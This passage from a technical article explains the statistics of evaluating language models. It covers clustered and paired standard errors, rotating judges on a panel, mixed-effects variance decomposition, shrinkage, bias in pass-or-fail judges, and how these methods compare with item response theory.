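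Miller also dealt with grouped questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so grouped questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the products of the scores' deviations from the mean for pairs of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

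Those ratios apply to one model's average score. In a paired comparison, the difficulty of a passage that is equally hard for both models cancels, so the correction may be smaller, but it can still matter. Suppose the 100 shared prompts in the example are 20 requests with five wordings each, and a policy's interaction is the same for all five wordings of a request. With one response per prompt, the standard error is then 0.221, compared with 0.141 for 100 unrelated prompts.

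Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise in its answers but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is the same as with one answer per question at the normal temperature. Lowering the temperature can also shift the model's average score.

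These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the resulting error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are inadequate for those with fewer than a few hundred. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise caused by the choice of questions (data noise) from the noise caused by variation in the model's answers (prediction noise). It measured both on a set of 500 mathematics questions, using 1,000 answers to each.

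Comparing many policies takes many tests, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that Miller's paired test is the two-model case of a statistical model with question effects, and extends it to any number of language models. In simulations with four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5 percent level found at least one false difference 19.2 percent of the time. Among six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in ordinary paired tests, but only three did after a correction for the number of tests.

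### Dividing the judging among several judges

When a single judge scores every policy, its strictness cancels out of the comparison, but its preference for particular policies remains however many prompts are added. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to spread a fixed number of judgments over a panel of judges. Five language models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers used the average of all five judges as the standard, then repeatedly simulated smaller evaluations with five judgments per question for each model.

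| How the five judgments were used | Kendall correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | 0.661 | 51.3% |
| A random judge scores each of five responses | 0.916 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one response | 0.938 | 27.2% |
| The five judges take turns over five responses | 0.960 | 20.0% |

Taking turns, the method called CyclicJudge, works best because it balances the judges and also samples five different responses. Let $\sigma_g^2$ be the variance between a policy's responses to one question, $\sigma_J^2$ the variance between judges' average scores for that policy, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. With $N$ questions, $B$ judgments per question and $K$ judges, the variances from response, judge and residual noise are

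$$\frac{K\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}{NB}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_J^2+\sigma_e^2}{NB}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}{NB}$$

for all judges on each response, random judges, and judges in turn. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the estimated variances were 0.266 between responses, 0.947 between judges and 1.486 for the rest. The three results are 0.0070, 0.0067 and 0.0044. Taking turns also works with one judgment per question if the judges rotate across shuffled questions.

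Zhu and colleagues report that differences between judges made up more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's benchmark score when one randomly chosen judge scored one response per question. This figure overstates the danger to rankings, because part of that variance comes from judges who are strict or lenient with every model. The first-place results also make the rankings look less stable than they were, because the top three models' average scores were so close (8.75, 8.72 and 8.61) that small errors could easily change the winner.

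The rotation also can't correct a bias that all five judges share, and it cancels only each judge's average bias toward a policy. If a judge is harsh on code and lenient on poems, that difference remains as noise. On MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations, single judges agreed much more on the ranking. One judge changed the top model in 20 percent of the simulations, and all three ways of using several judges reduced this to zero.

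### Finding out where the variation comes from

Before choosing how many prompts, judges and responses to use, an evaluator can run a pilot study, estimate the variance from each source and calculate the standard error of different designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* does this with a mixed-effects model. The model treats test items, which can be prompts paired with one or two responses, and the wording of instructions as random effects. It treats judges as fixed effects because evaluators usually choose them deliberately.

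The best design depended on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judges rated 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7 percent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions contributed about 80 percent of the variance, so adding questions helped most.

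The study also used 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, five wordings of the instructions and three language model judges. With 2,000 matches, 95 percent confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average of all the combinations only 78 percent of the time. Adding matches had made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the result for that judge and wording, which differed from the overall average. Averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when the judges used a five-point scale.

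Variation that looks harmless can also help a developer game a leaderboard. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model and reports only the best result, the study estimates that luck would add 56 points on these matches with a single judge and wording, 32 points when averaging over all judges and wordings, and 45 points with human votes.

Some published error bars don't account for the choice of prompts. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, computes its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. In one study, these intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the study also accounted for variation across tasks and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

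### Shrinkage

Mixed-effects models also help with categories that contain few prompts. They pull each category's estimate toward the overall average, and pull harder when the category has less data. This is called shrinkage, or partial pooling. If a policy's lead varies between categories with variance $\tau^2$, and the observed lead in one category has a standard error of $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{overall lead} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v^2}\,(\text{observed lead}-\text{overall lead}).$$

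Suppose a policy leads by 0.2 overall, its true lead varies between categories with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its measured lead on legal prompts is 1.0. With the noise and interactions from the earlier example, ten legal prompts give a standard error of 0.447, and the model estimates the legal lead at 0.45. With 100 legal prompts, the estimate would be 0.85. Pulling estimates toward the overall lead in this way would have reduced some of the lucky results in small language categories that Fleisig and colleagues copied thousands of times.

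Zhu and colleagues note that HiBayES, a framework the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, applies partial pooling to evaluations with little data. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which can group attempts by task and tasks by broader area. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, including how much tasks differ, and updates it with the data. With very few observations, the starting distributions can strongly affect the result, so the evaluator should try others to see how much the result changes.

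Shrinkage has a drawback when a category really is exceptional. A policy that is excellent at legal work but was tested on only ten legal prompts will look more ordinary at it than it is. The evaluator should report the raw average and the number of prompts alongside the shrunken estimate.

When every policy answers every prompt equally often, shrinking the prompt effects doesn't change the estimated differences between policies, which equal the differences between their raw averages. Shrinkage matters when the policies share only some of their prompts. Suppose two policies share 50 prompts and each answers another 50 alone. With the earlier standard deviations, the difference between their raw averages has a standard error of 0.245. A mixed-effects model gives more weight to the shared prompts, which reduces the standard error to 0.183.

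This gain depends on prompt difficulty being unrelated to which policy receives the prompt, an assumption that logs of ordinary use can easily violate. In the earlier example where A's users mostly asked easy questions and B's asked hard ones, a random effect for each prompt would not remove A's misleading lead. If the policies share no prompts, the model can't separate the effect of A's easier prompts from the effect of better responses. The evaluator would have to include difficulty as a fixed effect, subtract reference averages, or compare the policies only on prompts they share.

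### Can averaging mislead about quality?

Many judges give only a pass or a fail. Averaging these verdicts gives a pass rate, but in a logistic model, two policies with the same average quality can have different pass rates. Suppose every response from one policy has a quality of −1, which gives it a 27 percent chance of passing. Half of another policy's responses have a quality of −3 and a 5 percent chance of passing, and the other half have a quality of 1 and a 73 percent chance. The second policy's average quality is also −1, but its responses pass 39 percent of the time.

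If we add 2 to every quality, the result reverses. The consistent policy passes 73 percent of the time and the varied one 61 percent. The logistic curve bends upward below 50 percent and downward above it, so variation raises the average pass rate in the lower half and lowers it in the upper half.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, show how this can affect a comparison of two groups. They first had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a random order. The verdicts depended on the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding therefore used a logistic mixed-effects model:

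$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\theta_v+\beta Y_{\text{previous}}+\gamma F+u_t).$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the quality of item $v$, $Y_{\text{previous}}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the item before it, $F$ is 1 for the first item in a batch, and the random effect $u_t$ lets the judge's strictness vary between batches.

Simulations based on this model compared two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11. Raw averages favoured the more varied group 83.1 percent of the time with 30 batches and 98.1 percent with 150. The share of simulations showing a false but statistically significant difference rose from 18.1 to 54.9 percent, because more data reduced the noise but not the bias. A standard test based on the mixed-effects model kept false positives between 3.8 and 5.5 percent. When the groups were equally varied and one really was better, raw averages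 worked about as well as the mixed-effects model.

Ranking individual items is safer. A better item is more likely to be accepted, so the best item will have the highest raw average if the judge sees enough batches and the item's lead is larger than the small effect of neighbouring items.

Whether the raw average is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of $\theta_v$, but a company that wants as many acceptable responses as possible should prefer the policy with the higher pass rate, even if both policies have the same average $\theta_v$. Frick and colleagues averaged win rates instead of scores for a similar reason. The average of $\theta_v$ also gives heavy weight to differences that users might barely notice. Going from a 99 to a 99.9 percent chance of acceptance raises $\theta_v$ by 2.3, more than going from 50 to 90 percent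 does.

### Signs of a poor fit

A small panel gives a poor estimate of how much judges vary in general. With three judges, even if we knew each one's average strictness exactly, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 100 prompts, the same interval for prompt effects would stay within about 16 percent of the estimate. Having only a few policies causes the same problem if the evaluator treats them as a sample, for example to claim that a prompt set separates language models in general. The evaluator can instead treat the judges or policies as fixed, report the results for each, and limit the conclusion to that group.

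An estimated variance of exactly zero, which software often reports as a singular fit, is another warning sign. Mandujano Reyes got this estimate in a simulation even though he had built clustering into the pass-or-fail scores. Zhu and colleagues estimated zero variance between repeated MT-Bench responses for two models, and interpreted it as variation too small to detect against the other noise.

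Leaving out the prompt-by-policy interaction can make a result look far too certain. In the example with 100 shared prompts and five responses to each, a model without that term would give a standard error of about 0.058 instead of 0.099. A lead of 0.15 would then look statistically significant when it isn't. Barr and colleagues found that such omissions can cause very high false-positive rates in psychology experiments. The evaluator can check for the problem by averaging the response scores for each prompt and computing Miller's paired standard error. If this is much larger than the model's standard error, the model is probably missing an interaction. With one judge and only one response per prompt from each policy, the omission does no harm because the noise term absorbs the interaction.

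Leaving out the question effects had the opposite result for Mandujano Reyes. His first model of the MMLU-Pro scores had random effects for the 14 subjects but not for the questions, and gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding random effects for the questions reduced it to 0.0130, close to the paired result of 0.0128. The second model still assumes that no language model is especially good at a whole subject, so it would need a subject-by-model interaction to generalize to new subjects.

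Related prompts also need to be treated as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several wordings of each question and keeps those wordings together when resampling, for the same reason that an evaluator resamples whole prompts. An evaluator who suspects hidden groups, such as prompts that one person wrote from a template, can check whether clustering by group greatly increases the standard error.

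### How this differs from item response theory

The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, is a mixed-effects logistic regression if the abilities are fixed effects and each prompt's difficulty is a random effect. NIST used mixed-effects models to estimate question difficulties as well as accuracy. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties.

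The two approaches differ when discrimination varies between prompts. The two-parameter model multiplies an unknown discrimination by an unknown ability. An ordinary mixed-effects model can't do this, but it can include prompt-by-policy interactions, so C can beat B on easy prompts and lose on hard ones. Some models combine features of both. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models judges' preferences with a discrimination for each judge, as in item response theory, and shrinks the judge and condition effects, as in a mixed-effects model.

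Evaluators usually fit item response models and mixed-effects models for different purposes. Item response theory helps when the prompts themselves matter, such as when shortening a test or finding faulty questions. It can also help when policies have answered different subsets of the prompts, a problem that *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) addresses. A mixed-effects model is more useful for deciding whether a lead would hold on new prompts, and whether to spend the next part of the budget on more prompts, responses or judges.
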